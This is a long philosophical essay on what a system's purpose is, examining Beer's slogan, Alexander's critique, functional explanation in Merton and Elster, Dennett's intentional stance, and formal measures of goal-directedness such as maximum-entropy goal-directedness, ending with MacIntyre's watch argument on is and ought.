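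One reader explained how we might discover an owner's priorities. A cat kept for company may still catch the occasional mouse. If mice are chewing holes in the bags of rice and the owner keeps feeding the cat as much as ever, catching mice is not the main reason for having it. Farmers who want mice caught don't feed their barn cats much. This is a good test, but it tests what the owner wants, by comparing what the owner does with what someone who really wanted fewer mice would do.

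Other readers thought Alexander was too generous to hospitals. Surgeons kept operating with unwashed hands for decades after some of their colleagues had shown that washing saved lives. A hospital may also have little motive to exceed the usual standard of care, so perhaps its purpose is the trade-off it has reached between cures and costs. Someone replied that this is like saying a car's purpose is the trade-off between fuel economy and engine power. That reply seems right. The surgeons' failure to wash their hands shows that they cared about things besides their patients' survival, such as their pride, but not that they were aiming for the death rate they got.

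Aims also help us predict what would happen in circumstances that have never arisen. Alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone and discovered chemical reactions instead. According to the slogan, the purpose of alchemy was to discover those reactions, or perhaps to expose alchemists to mercury fumes. But we would not expect an alchemist who had made the stone to go back to his experiments with phosphorus.

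### Evidence of a hidden aim

According to Alexander, the most popular defence of the slogan was that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. He agrees that we should consider this. How seriously we should take this possibility depends on how often a sincere institution would fail in the same way.

Let H be the hypothesis that an institution has a hidden aim, and F the fact that people have tolerated its failure for years. By Bayes' theorem:

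P(H | F) = P(F | H)P(H) / [P(F | H)P(H) + P(F | not H)P(not H)]

Suppose that 5 per cent of institutions have a hidden aim, and 90 per cent of those show this kind of failure. If the task is so hard that 45 per cent of sincere institutions also fail this way, the failure raises the probability of a hidden aim to about 10 per cent. If the task is so easy that only 5 per cent of sincere institutions fail this way, the probability rises to about 49 per cent. In both cases the failure is evidence for a hidden aim in the sense that it makes one more likely, which Carnap distinguished from making one likely.

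Aashish Reddy's defence of the slogan in *Come On Scott Alexander* depends on much the same difference. Reddy recommends it only where an institution's structure, rather than the difficulty of its task, causes the results. There isn't much the Ukrainian army could change in order to win. If it could win by changing and didn't, we could reasonably wonder whether its purpose was really to give status to certain elites. The slogan applies better to a civil service that talks about rapid innovation but rewards caution and slowness.

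Reddy also argues that goals are states of mind and so belong to individuals, whereas purposes belong to systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may have different goals, as the three legislators did for their railway. Reddy therefore looks for a system's purpose in its stable pattern of behaviour and the problems it solves for its surroundings. Alexander uses "goal" and "purpose" as synonyms, so part of their dispute is verbal.

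But Reddy's version gives up the slogan in the cases Alexander raised. Reddy says we have to work out the hospital's purpose from its structure, since its results mostly reflect how hard cancer is to cure. If so, its purpose may differ from what it does. The same is true of the thermostat in Reddy's own example, which would keep its target even if its boiler were too small to ever reach it.

On Elhage's second reading, persistent harm suggests that the people who designed or run a system intend that harm. Elhage thinks this inference is useful if people weigh it against other evidence. When Alexander searched Twitter for the slogan, he mostly found people praising it without applying it to anything. Those who did give an example almost always picked the effect they liked least. One of his commenters thought that American courts and prisons lock up too many people, especially people of colour,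 and that this might be what some of those involved want. Someone whose tweet he included in his original post claimed nearly the opposite, that the courts let criminals off lightly because the courts' purpose is to expose the public to violent crime. Both inferred an aim from results they objected to, but the results alone can't show whether either is right.

Alexander prefers to explain the imprisonment rate as a compromise between people who worry about crime and people who worry about the rights of suspects. He calls this obviously true, but it needs evidence just as the other explanations do. Evidence that somebody wants a harmful result could be a memo saying so, or a person who gains from the harm and has blocked a cheap way to prevent it.

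### Accepting a known side effect

The commenter Ersatz took the slogan to mean that if a system takes its side effects into account and goes ahead, they are as much a part of its purpose as the benefits. Alexander answers by imagining a New York department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its network of pipes, so it also provides some transport. The department clearly differs from the bus system, and the natural way to describe the difference is that emitting carbon dioxide is the department's purpose but only a side effect of the bus system, while the reverse is true of transport.

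Another defender cited a joke about a man who complains that coyotes keep eating his outdoor cats. Each time, he gets another cat from the shelter. His neighbour remarks that it sounds as if he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man doesn't want to feed coyotes, but by the third or fourth cat he knows what will happen, and the neighbour can blame him for letting it happen without claiming that he wants it to. Accepting a bad result is often enough to justify criticism. If the bus company could buy cleaner buses for the same price and didn't, its passengers would have a fair complaint even though nobody at the company wanted the fumes.

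Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a test based on the principle of double effect, a Catholic doctrine about acts with both good and bad effects. If the system could do the good without the bad, would it happily switch? She thinks that a cancer hospital would, but that the system built around the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews, would not. Alexander found the test interesting but asked how it applies to a charity that helps the poor and pays its chief executive a high salary. The board, the staff and the donors might all be glad to help the poor just as much without paying the salary, while the chief executive would not. The test works well for a single person, but to apply it to a charity we first have to know whose willingness counts.

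### Incentives and rewards

Some of Alexander's commenters defended the slogan with Pournelle's Iron Law. As one of them explained it, an agency set up to solve a problem soon employs people who need the problem to continue. Alexander replied by asking whether there would be fewer fires if we abolished the fire department. There wouldn't, but this shows only that fire departments do more good than harm. A fire department could put out thousands of fires a year and still oppose a sprinkler law that would let the city close half its stations. Alexander's question doesn't refute the modest claim that incentives have some influence on results. But that claim is true of nearly every organisation, so we can't use it to work out what a particular one is for.

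Incentives are also hard to assign to "the system" when several organisations are involved. In Alexander's account of homelessness in San Francisco, some groups build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it says it does, and the conflict between them prolongs homelessness. An observer will find a system that keeps people homeless only by counting all the groups as one, and that system can have this effect even if nobody in it wants that.

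A former Meta employee proposed amending the slogan to say that a system's purpose is whatever it rewards its people for. Meta says it is building the future of human connection, but according to the former employee, it judges its staff by how long they get people to look at screens and click on advertisements, so under the amended slogan that is its purpose. The former employee also knew a hospital doctor whose employer judged her on whether patients felt cared for, whether they received diagnoses of treatable conditions, and how much the hospital could bill. On this view, improving patients' health is not part of the hospital's purpose, because the hospital doesn't reward anyone for it.

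A system's purpose is better defined by what the system rewards than by everything it does. This definition excludes carbon dioxide emissions from the bus system's purposes, because drivers are not rewarded for producing them. It also allows a system to fail at its purpose, since a company can keep offering commission on a product that nobody buys. People can often check what an organisation rewards by reading its rules for pay and promotion.

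But organisations often reward the wrong thing by mistake. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, and some residents cut off the tails and let the rats go so the animals could breed. If a system's purpose is what it rewards, the programme's purpose was to collect tails, and it succeeded. The officials thought it had failed, because they wanted fewer rats.

Rewards inside an organisation can also serve a further aim. A political party that wants to change the law needs power, and to get power it needs money, so it may reward its fundraisers for donations. The proposer of the amendment answered that this is reasonable if the party also rewards the higher goal, or at least checks that fundraising isn't damaging that goal. But we can't tell from the rewards alone which goal is higher, because that depends on what the party wants the money for. An organisation's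 rewards are therefore good evidence of what the people in charge want, but not the same thing.

### Merton's latent functions and Elster's mechanism

Before Beer, the American sociologist Robert Merton had noticed that institutions do useful things that nobody planned. In 1949 he introduced the terms "manifest function" and "latent function", which Jerry Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, counts among Merton's most important contributions. In a passage reproduced in *Sociological Theory*, Merton defines both as objective consequences that help a specified person, group or system to adjust or adapt. Manifest functions are intended, while latent functions are neither intended nor recognised.

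Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi of Arizona. The ceremony doesn't make it rain, but Merton points out that calling it superstition doesn't explain why the group performs it. The ceremony may help hold the group together by gathering its scattered members. One of Alexander's commenters read Beer's slogan in a similarly charitable way, as a warning to reformers to find out what else a system does before they change it, in case some of those effects are worth keeping.

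Merton's definition is more careful than the slogan in two respects. It excludes the fumes from the buses, which don't help anyone adapt. It also requires us to specify who benefits, so it can account for Beer's spare parts, which arrived in a way that suited the company and not its customer. However, it doesn't cover effects that are unintended but well known. A hospital's founder may never have thought about jobs, for example, but people in the town know that the hospital provides two thousand of them.

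Even if the rain ceremony unites the Hopi, it doesn't follow that they hold it for that reason, or that they would stop if it no longer united them. The assumption that this does follow is named after the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Functional Explanation*, a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster, Malinowski's principle is that all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them, whether or not anyone intends or recognises those consequences.

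Elster thinks this is far too easy. He allows us to explain a practice X by its effect Y on a group Z only if:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X don't intend Y.
4. The members of Z don't recognise Y, or don't recognise that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

The first four conditions roughly describe a latent function. The fifth requires a mechanism that links the effect to the survival of the practice, as natural selection links pumping to the survival of hearts. For the Hopi, the mechanism might be that people who feel closer to their neighbours after one ceremony are more eager to attend the next, but this would have to be checked.

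Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984), accuses Marxist writers of ignoring this condition. He says they tend to assume that every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and survives because it does. If the state does something that harms capitalists now, these writers say it will benefit capitalists in the long run. Elster objects that one can defend any conclusion by choosing a convenient time scale. He adds that if the state survives because of its effects on capitalists, the early harm should weaken or change it before the later benefit arrives. Only someone who intends the later benefit can accept a loss for its sake. Without evidence that anyone intended it, the explanation amounts to a conspiracy theory. Alexander makes much the same complaint about the slogan.

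The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's use of such explanations, replied that we can have good evidence for one before we know the mechanism. People could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, long before Darwin explained how this came about. This is a fair point about birds, since there are many species to compare, but it helps less with a single police force. To judge the claim that a force tolerates crime because crime brings it money, we need to know at least whether its budget rises when crime does, and whether the extra money makes it less inclined to solve cases.

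Elster wanted Marxists to use game theory instead, according to a summary of his *Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory* on Greg's Philosophy Blog. Game theory is appealing because it can explain an arms race, for example, without a hidden purpose. Each of two countries builds missiles because it fears that the other will, although both would be better off if neither did. Alexander uses the same example, and finds it strange to say that the two countries form a system whose purpose is to have an arms race.

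Even proof that an effect helps to sustain the system producing it doesn't provide a standard for judging whether that system has malfunctioned. A complicated tax code creates work for tax advisers, who then lobby against simplifying it. The advisers intend this effect, so it isn't a latent function, but their income does help to keep the code complicated. If a government simplified the code anyway, nobody would say that the code had malfunctioned.

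### No room for failure

A system fails at a purpose if that purpose is not among the things it does. Taken literally, the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" means that a system's purposes are exactly the things it does, so no system can fail at a purpose. The weaker claim that a system's purposes are some of the things it does has the same result, because every purpose would still be something the system does.

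Someone could allow for occasional failure by defining a system's purpose as what it usually does. A hospital that had cured most of its patients for fifty years could then count as failing during one bad winter. But if the bad results continued for long enough, they would become its purpose, and it would no longer be failing. And if a new chief began to solve burglaries after a police force had neglected them for twenty years, then on this version of the slogan the force would at first be failing at its purpose of neglecting burglaries.

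Beer himself didn't talk about organisations this way. *The Viable System Model* has a section on the "pathology" of organisations, in which Beer traces breakdowns to malfunctions in one of the five subsystems he thought every lasting organisation needs. He also complained that police procedures were not varied enough to suppress crime. By his slogan, if the police don't suppress crime, suppressing it isn't their purpose, and it is then hard to see what was wrong with their procedures.

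Beer measured organisations against viability, which he defined as the capacity for independent existence. He pointed out that an organisation may exist today and still be close to collapse, and he thought many hospitals and universities were. Viability therefore leaves room for failure, but it is still a standard of survival, like the one organisational theories apply to hearts and kidneys. A hospital that cures hardly anyone may survive comfortably if its beds stay full and the insurers keep paying, and a councillor can call it a bad hospital without predicting that it will close.

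## Purpose as the goal that best explains behaviour

Alexander defended the idea that a hospital is trying to cure people partly because it predicts what the hospital will do. Some philosophers and computer scientists turn this kind of success into a definition:

X has the goal G if and only if the hypothesis that X is pursuing G explains and predicts X's behaviour better than any rival hypothesis.

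On this definition, a thing can have a goal without having a mind, a feedback loop or a history of natural selection. But the definition needs a criterion for what makes one hypothesis better than another.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what such an agent would do.

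*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares the three stances using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a single rule about their neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that a pattern of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so a pattern could also play chess. To predict its next move from the physical stance, we would need to apply the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. From the intentional stance, we only need to work out its best move. This is far quicker but riskier, because the pattern may play badly.

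Dennett thinks that goals and beliefs are real in the way that patterns are. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white bars, with a few dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, far more than the description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description.

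Dennett also compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which help us predict how things will fall even though they are not physical parts of anything. Anyone can define a useless point just as exactly, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost. Goals deserve to be taken seriously because, like centres of gravity, they are useful for prediction. Dennett rejects astrology by the same test, since nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

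### Does natural selection explain purpose away?

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks that science should do without purposes altogether. In the National Humanities Center's *The Disenchanted Naturalist’s Guide to Reality* (2009), he argued that naturalism, roughly the view that science describes everything there is, forces a very disillusioned view of life on us. He pressed the point in an exchange of letters with Dennett, which Tufts University dates to November 2020. As Ammann reports it, Rosenberg's argument runs roughly as follows:

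1. Natural selection can explain what living things do, including why people feel that they have purposes.
2. Science should not include a concept that adds nothing to its explanations.
3. So science should not include purposes, unless somebody can show how natural selection turns reasons into causes.

Dennett agrees that our purposes have a Darwinian origin, but argues that they still add something. A parent tells a child to eat an apple every day because apples are healthy, and the child eats more apples, so the parent's idea of what apples are for has changed what happens. In "Real Patterns" Dennett gives a similar example, a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this from what passers-by will take it to mean, but hardly at all from its colour or typeface.

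Dennett also calls purposes a "user-illusion", a simplified way for creatures with limited minds to keep track of what matters to them. Colours are another example. Physicists can describe light without mentioning colour, but people can still use colour to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

Rosenberg's first premise may be true, but it doesn't make purposes redundant. Natural selection helps explain why people like sweet things, but not why Anna will take the bus to the market on Saturday when the corner shop has run out of apples. We can predict that trip if we know what she wants and believes. A complete account of her brain might predict it too, but nobody could use such an account for everyday predictions, and it wouldn't make the shorter explanation false.

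Dennett argues that an observer can't read just any purpose into behaviour, because of what he calls the cryptographer's constraint. It is hard to compose even a small crossword with two different solutions, and practically impossible to compose a long coded message with two. So if we find one sensible way to decode the message, we have almost certainly found the right one. Dennett thinks the same applies to interpreting what people say and do.

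This seems to conflict with a case in "Real Patterns", where Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They usually make the same predictions, and when they differ each is sometimes right. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting that she would order the steak. If neither does better in the long run, no deeper fact settles which interpretation is correct. The two views are compatible if good rival interpretations are rare and mostly agree, though the rivals may still disagree in the case that people care about most.

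### The shortest description

John Wentworth, the John of Ramana and colleagues' dialogue about the hammer, suggested in 2024 how to compare a goal with its rivals. Sometimes the shortest computer program that generates some data has this form:

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

This means "choose the option x that scores highest on the objective, among those the constraints allow". Wentworth says that if a program of this form is much shorter than any program of another form, the thing is well modelled as having been optimised for that objective.

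Steve imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Wentworth says that the pile has the purpose of fitting together, although the pieces had no such purpose when they were scattered among the world's other driftwood. We can describe the pile briefly as pieces chosen to fit, whereas a list of their shapes would be very long. That short description would work just as well if the sea had happened to wash the pieces up together, so this proposal, unlike the selected-effect theory, allows a swamp heart to be for pumping.

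Steve objects that we could also describe a rock very briefly if we knew the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed. Wentworth replies that we should ask how much an objective shortens the description given what we already know. Accounting for existing knowledge matters because physicists can write many of their laws as optimisation problems, in which a moving object follows the path that minimises a quantity called action. If that were enough to give an object a goal, every falling rock would have one. On Wentworth's proposal, a rock has a goal only if a further objective shortens the description of what the laws leave unexplained.

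### A robot and its charger

Suppose a robot makes 100 left-or-right choices, and 96 of them take it towards its charger. Between choices, somebody moves the charger from side to side in no particular order and records its position. A lamp stands beside the charger and moves with it.

Listing the choices takes 100 bits, one for each. If we instead assume that the robot is heading for the charger and has an error rate of 4 per cent, an efficient code uses very few bits for the expected choices and more for the surprising ones:

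96 × log₂(1/0.96) + 4 × log₂(1/0.04) ≈ 6 + 19 ≈ 24 bits (before rounding, 5.7 + 18.6)

We also have to state the goal. If this takes 30 bits, the whole description takes 54, which is 46 fewer than the list. If we had no word for chargers and needed 80 bits to state the goal, the total would be 104, and listing the choices would be shorter.

Another alternative to the goal explanation is the simple rule "turn to the side where the charger is", which mentions no goal and predicts the same 96 choices in about as few words. To show that the robot has a goal as well as a reflex, we would have to put furniture in its way. If it backs out of dead ends and goes round the sofa, we need more and more rules to describe what it does, whereas "it is trying to reach the charger" stays the same length.

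"Towards the lamp" also predicts 96 of the choices. The cryptographer's constraint doesn't help here, because the two goals fit the same behaviour only because the lamp was always next to the charger. Suppose somebody now keeps the lamp on the opposite side from the charger, and the robot makes another 100 choices, again with 96 towards the charger. The charger hypothesis needs another 24 bits. The lamp hypothesis, with its 4 per cent error rate, needs about 446, more than four times as many as a plain list.

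The experiment favours the charger over the lamp as the robot's goal. The lamp would explain the choices equally well if the robot was heading for it during the first 100 and avoiding it during the second 100, but this explanation takes longer to state and gives no reason for the change. The experiment doesn't distinguish the charger from other possible goals, such as the charger's faint hum.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

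MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They represent a possible goal by a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success at U, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. They then take whichever of these patterns best predicts what the thing really does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing:

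MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the thing's actual behaviour, and π* ranges over the most random ways of achieving each level of success. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the thing makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average under π.

Suppose that U gives the robot 1 point for each turn towards the charger and −1 for each turn away. The best π* turns towards the charger 96 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, this gives:

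MEG ≈ 100 × (1 − 0.24) = 76 bits

This is the number of bits that the charger hypothesis saved in the last example, before we counted the bits needed to state the goal. A robot that turned at random would score zero, and one that always turned towards the charger would score 100. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

A high score doesn't show that the robot's purpose is to reach the charger. The robot would also have scored 76 if it had turned away from the charger 96 times, because MEG measures how unlikely its results are to be accidental, whether they are good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

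MEG also doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal, so a robot could score the full 100 bits for the "goal" of making exactly the choices it made. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes rather than over the system's own actions, and mention that one could instead penalise complicated goals. Wentworth's proposal does penalise them: a goal that consists of 100 arbitrary choices would take about 100 bits to state, so it would save nothing.

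It is harder to tell an end from the means to it. Suppose the robot's choices affect its battery only by affecting where it goes. A theorem in the paper then implies that the robot's score for reaching certain places is at least as high as its score for having a full battery. So MEG can't show that the robot wants to be at the charger only for the electricity. An experimenter could investigate this by unplugging the charger.

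MEG can also be higher for a goal other than the one the designer intended. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any of up to four squares at the edge of a grid. The best policy was to go to the nearest ones. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted this policy, they found one that rewarded only those squares, and it scored higher than the reward they had used.

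Other researchers formalise the intentional stance differently. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting in the best way for its goal, rather than whether treating it as an agent gives the best predictions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute states that combine features of beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires are worth considering together because a robot that turns away from its charger may not want to reach it, or may want to and be mistaken about where it is.

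### Is the choice of goal arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we have made four choices, which together form a "reference frame". We have to decide:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which causal variables to use when we ask whether it is the source of its actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
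- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

The choice about goals matters most here. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. When we infer goals mathematically from behaviour, a reward of zero for every outcome fits whatever a system does, because it makes all the system's choices equally good. We need a further principle to exclude goals like these, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

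Abel and colleagues are right that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal. They call the principle arbitrary because it doesn't come from the system itself, but some principles can still be better than others. The goal of "zero reward whatever happens" doesn't help us predict the robot's choices, so it saves no bits and has a MEG of zero. The rock's supposed goal doesn't help us predict where the rock will roll either. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour therefore has a reason to prefer a principle that excludes both goals. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose a frame, but they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their claim to future work.

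Their point about boundaries is harder to answer. They give the example of a learning program that uses a random number generator, which we can count as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings. Suppose our robot has such a generator, and the generator overruled the steering program four times. If the generator is part of the robot, the robot turned away from the charger four times. If it isn't, the robot aimed for the charger every time and something outside it interfered. Both descriptions predict the same movements, so we can't choose between them by how well they predict.

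### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If the mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, we can't tell from its path whether it wanted to end up there.

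These cases show that MEG can miss a goal, as it would with the explorers who looked for El Dorado. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by treating the score as evidence, and say a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. To find out about the mouse, we could put it in a maze that does contain cheese.

A system may also have a goal but be bad at reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent finding its way across a grid. Its moves were further from optimal on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. Those routes are also harder to plan, so the worse moves don't show that the agent was less goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a partial solution, which is to test what an agent can do and then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

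Their argument about detail is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or to stop another mouse from getting it? However precisely we describe a goal, we can add another condition and ask whether it was also part of the goal. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping cheddar for mozzarella, just as moving the lamp settled one about the robot, but no series of experiments will settle them all. Still, people who disagree about a purpose usually have two or three candidates in mind, and one experiment may be enough to decide between those.

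Other agents make the measurement harder still. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one turns away, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They acknowledge that being unable to measure something doesn't prove it is absent.

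Looking inside the agent might avoid these problems, but one attempt to do so failed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, since different weights can do the same job. But they tried only a few kinds of program on raw weights, and they admit that the choice of program may explain the failure. The result doesn't rule out finding a goal by studying how the parts of a network work together.

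Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only the relation between a system and the model used to describe it. They accept that such measures can be useful, but would rather watch agents in realistic simulations without first assuming goals. Their approach would avoid some mistakes, but whoever runs the simulation still has to decide which behaviour to record.

### Subjective or relative

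Several papers accept that attributions of agency or goals are relative, but differ over how much this matters. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticises the intentional stance because its result may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and looks for a formal definition instead. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agency relative to choices about boundaries, objects and periods of time, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". It holds that these choices are part of specifying what we are studying, and that we should compare systems only when we have made the same choices for each. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's test seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

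A claim can be relative without being subjective. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, the robot's choices take 54 bits to describe for someone who can state the goal in 30 bits, and 104 for someone who needs 80. Each person can check the other's figure. In the dialogue with Wentworth, Steve also places functions somewhere between deep facts about the universe and mere opinions. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author also base their test for real patterns on how far one can compress some data given other information.

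Differences in background knowledge also matter less as evidence accumulates. Over 10,000 choices at the same error rate, the charger hypothesis would save about 7,600 bits. It then makes almost no difference whether the hypothesis takes 30 bits or 80 to state, so both people should agree that the charger helps explain what the robot does.

But the comparison with speed is imperfect. We can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track, and both describe the same motion. Donald Davidson thought rival interpretations of a person were like this, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett disagreed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, as Brown's and Jones's did about Ella.

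People can also choose what to count as behaviour. A critic who looks only at a police force's budget requests may conclude that the force wants money, while a chief who looks only at where it sends patrols may conclude that it wants to catch burglars. Even if both state their choices openly and do the calculations correctly, they still have to argue about which behaviour matters. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the point that a measure like MEG shows that behaviour is close to what would maximise some objective, not that a particular objective is the agent's own.

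### The robot's four other choices

The 4 per cent error rate in the description of the robot means only that four predictions based on the charger hypothesis were wrong. Similarly, if a forecaster predicts rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 96 of them, the four dry days are errors in the forecast rather than in the weather. The robot's four other choices become its own errors if we assume that it was supposed to reach the charger.

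The same choices can count as successes under a different goal. Suppose a cat was lying in front of the charger on those four occasions. The goal "Go to the charger, but keep away from the cat" then fits all 100 choices. If mentioning the cat adds 15 bits to the goal, the whole description takes 45 bits instead of 54, so the new goal is the better explanation and the robot made no errors.

We can't always identify which choices are errors by predicting behaviour better. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both say it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

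Even when we settle on a goal, a system that makes too many wrong choices no longer has that goal. If stating the robot's goal takes 30 bits, the charger hypothesis saves no bits once 19 of the 100 choices are wrong. We would then have no reason to say that the robot was trying to reach its charger and doing it badly. A longer record would reveal a weaker tendency, but a robot that turned at random would have no goal, so it could not be failing at one.

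A system can have a purpose in this sense even if it never achieves it. A robot with worn wheels might turn towards its charger 100 times and never arrive, but reaching the charger would still be the goal that best explains its choices. This sense of purpose therefore leaves more room for failure than Beer's slogan does.

This account also supports a standard-relative "ought". If the robot's goal is to reach the charger and the charger is on the left, the robot ought to turn left. But suppose its owner bought it to clean the floor, and it spends all day going back to its charger. It is very good at pursuing the goal that best explains its behaviour, but she has good reason to return it to the shop because it isn't cleaning the floor.

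## From having a purpose to what ought to happen

The owner who takes her robot back to the shop reasons from its purpose to what is wrong with it, and then to what she should do. Many philosophers distrust this reasoning because of a principle they credit to David Hume, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. "This robot is for cleaning floors" looks like a premise about what is. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that purposes are an exception to the principle, and used a watch as his example.

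### A bad watch

From the premise that a watch is "grossly inaccurate and irregular in time-keeping", MacIntyre infers that it is a bad watch. The passage comes from his book *After Virtue*, which *MacIntyre on the Is-Ought Problem* (2015) quotes at length. He thinks the inference is valid because "watch" is a functional concept, meaning that we define a watch by the purpose we expect it to serve. With every step written out, the argument is:

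1. This watch is for telling the time.
2. It tells the time badly.
3. A thing that does badly what it is for is, to that extent, a bad thing of its kind.
4. So this is, to that extent, a bad watch.

MacIntyre states only the premise about performance. On his view, anyone who understands the word "watch" already accepts the other two.

Whether the watch is for telling the time depends on the sense of "for". If it means what the maker intended, the watch is for telling the time. Beer's slogan doesn't give that result, because a watch that loses an hour a day would then have losing an hour a day as one of its purposes, and would fulfil it perfectly. Nor does a causal role once the watch has stopped, because a stopped watch can no longer tell anybody the time. The purpose must also be one that the object has as a watch. If a woman wears her grandfather's stopped watch to remember him by, it serves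 her purpose very well but is still a bad watch.

How badly a watch tells the time depends on what people need the time for. A watch that loses ten seconds a day is good enough for catching trains. After thirty days at sea, though, it will be five minutes slow. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who relies on the watch will get the ship's longitude wrong by 1.25 degrees, or about 75 nautical miles at the equator. Once we know the use, though, anyone with a better clock can check whether the watch is good enough.

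The premise that links a watch's performance to its being a bad watch is the most disputed. Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, points out that the inference needs an unstated premise, "Every inaccurate watch is a bad watch", and accuses MacIntyre of including the evaluation in the definition of a watch and then drawing it as a conclusion. If accuracy were part of the definition, he adds, an inaccurate watch would not be a watch, and nobody could repair an inaccurate watch.

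*Factual and Evaluative* (2021), a reply to Vallicella, argues that the definition includes a standard but doesn't require a thing to meet it. We can't understand what a timepiece is without knowing that some keep better time than others. Someone who straps a live mouse to their wrist and calls it a watch, with no idea what would count as its keeping good or bad time, hasn't understood the word. This seems right, and it resembles how defenders of selected effects explain why diseased hearts still count as hearts. The reply also argues that "watches can be evaluated according to how well they keep time" is a factual statement, because saying it doesn't evaluate any watch.

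If so, MacIntyre's argument is valid, but its conclusion, "This is a bad watch", means only that the watch falls short of the standard for watches. Someone can accept that and still have no reason to mend the watch, replace it or care about it.

### "Good" and its noun

Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, explains why the step from doing a job badly to being a bad thing of that kind feels so natural. Some adjectives, which he calls predicative, can be separated from their nouns. One person might see that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and together they would know that it is a red car. Nobody could discover a good car this way, because "good" is what he calls attributive, like "big". An attributive adjective takes its standard from the noun, which is why a big flea isn't a big animal.

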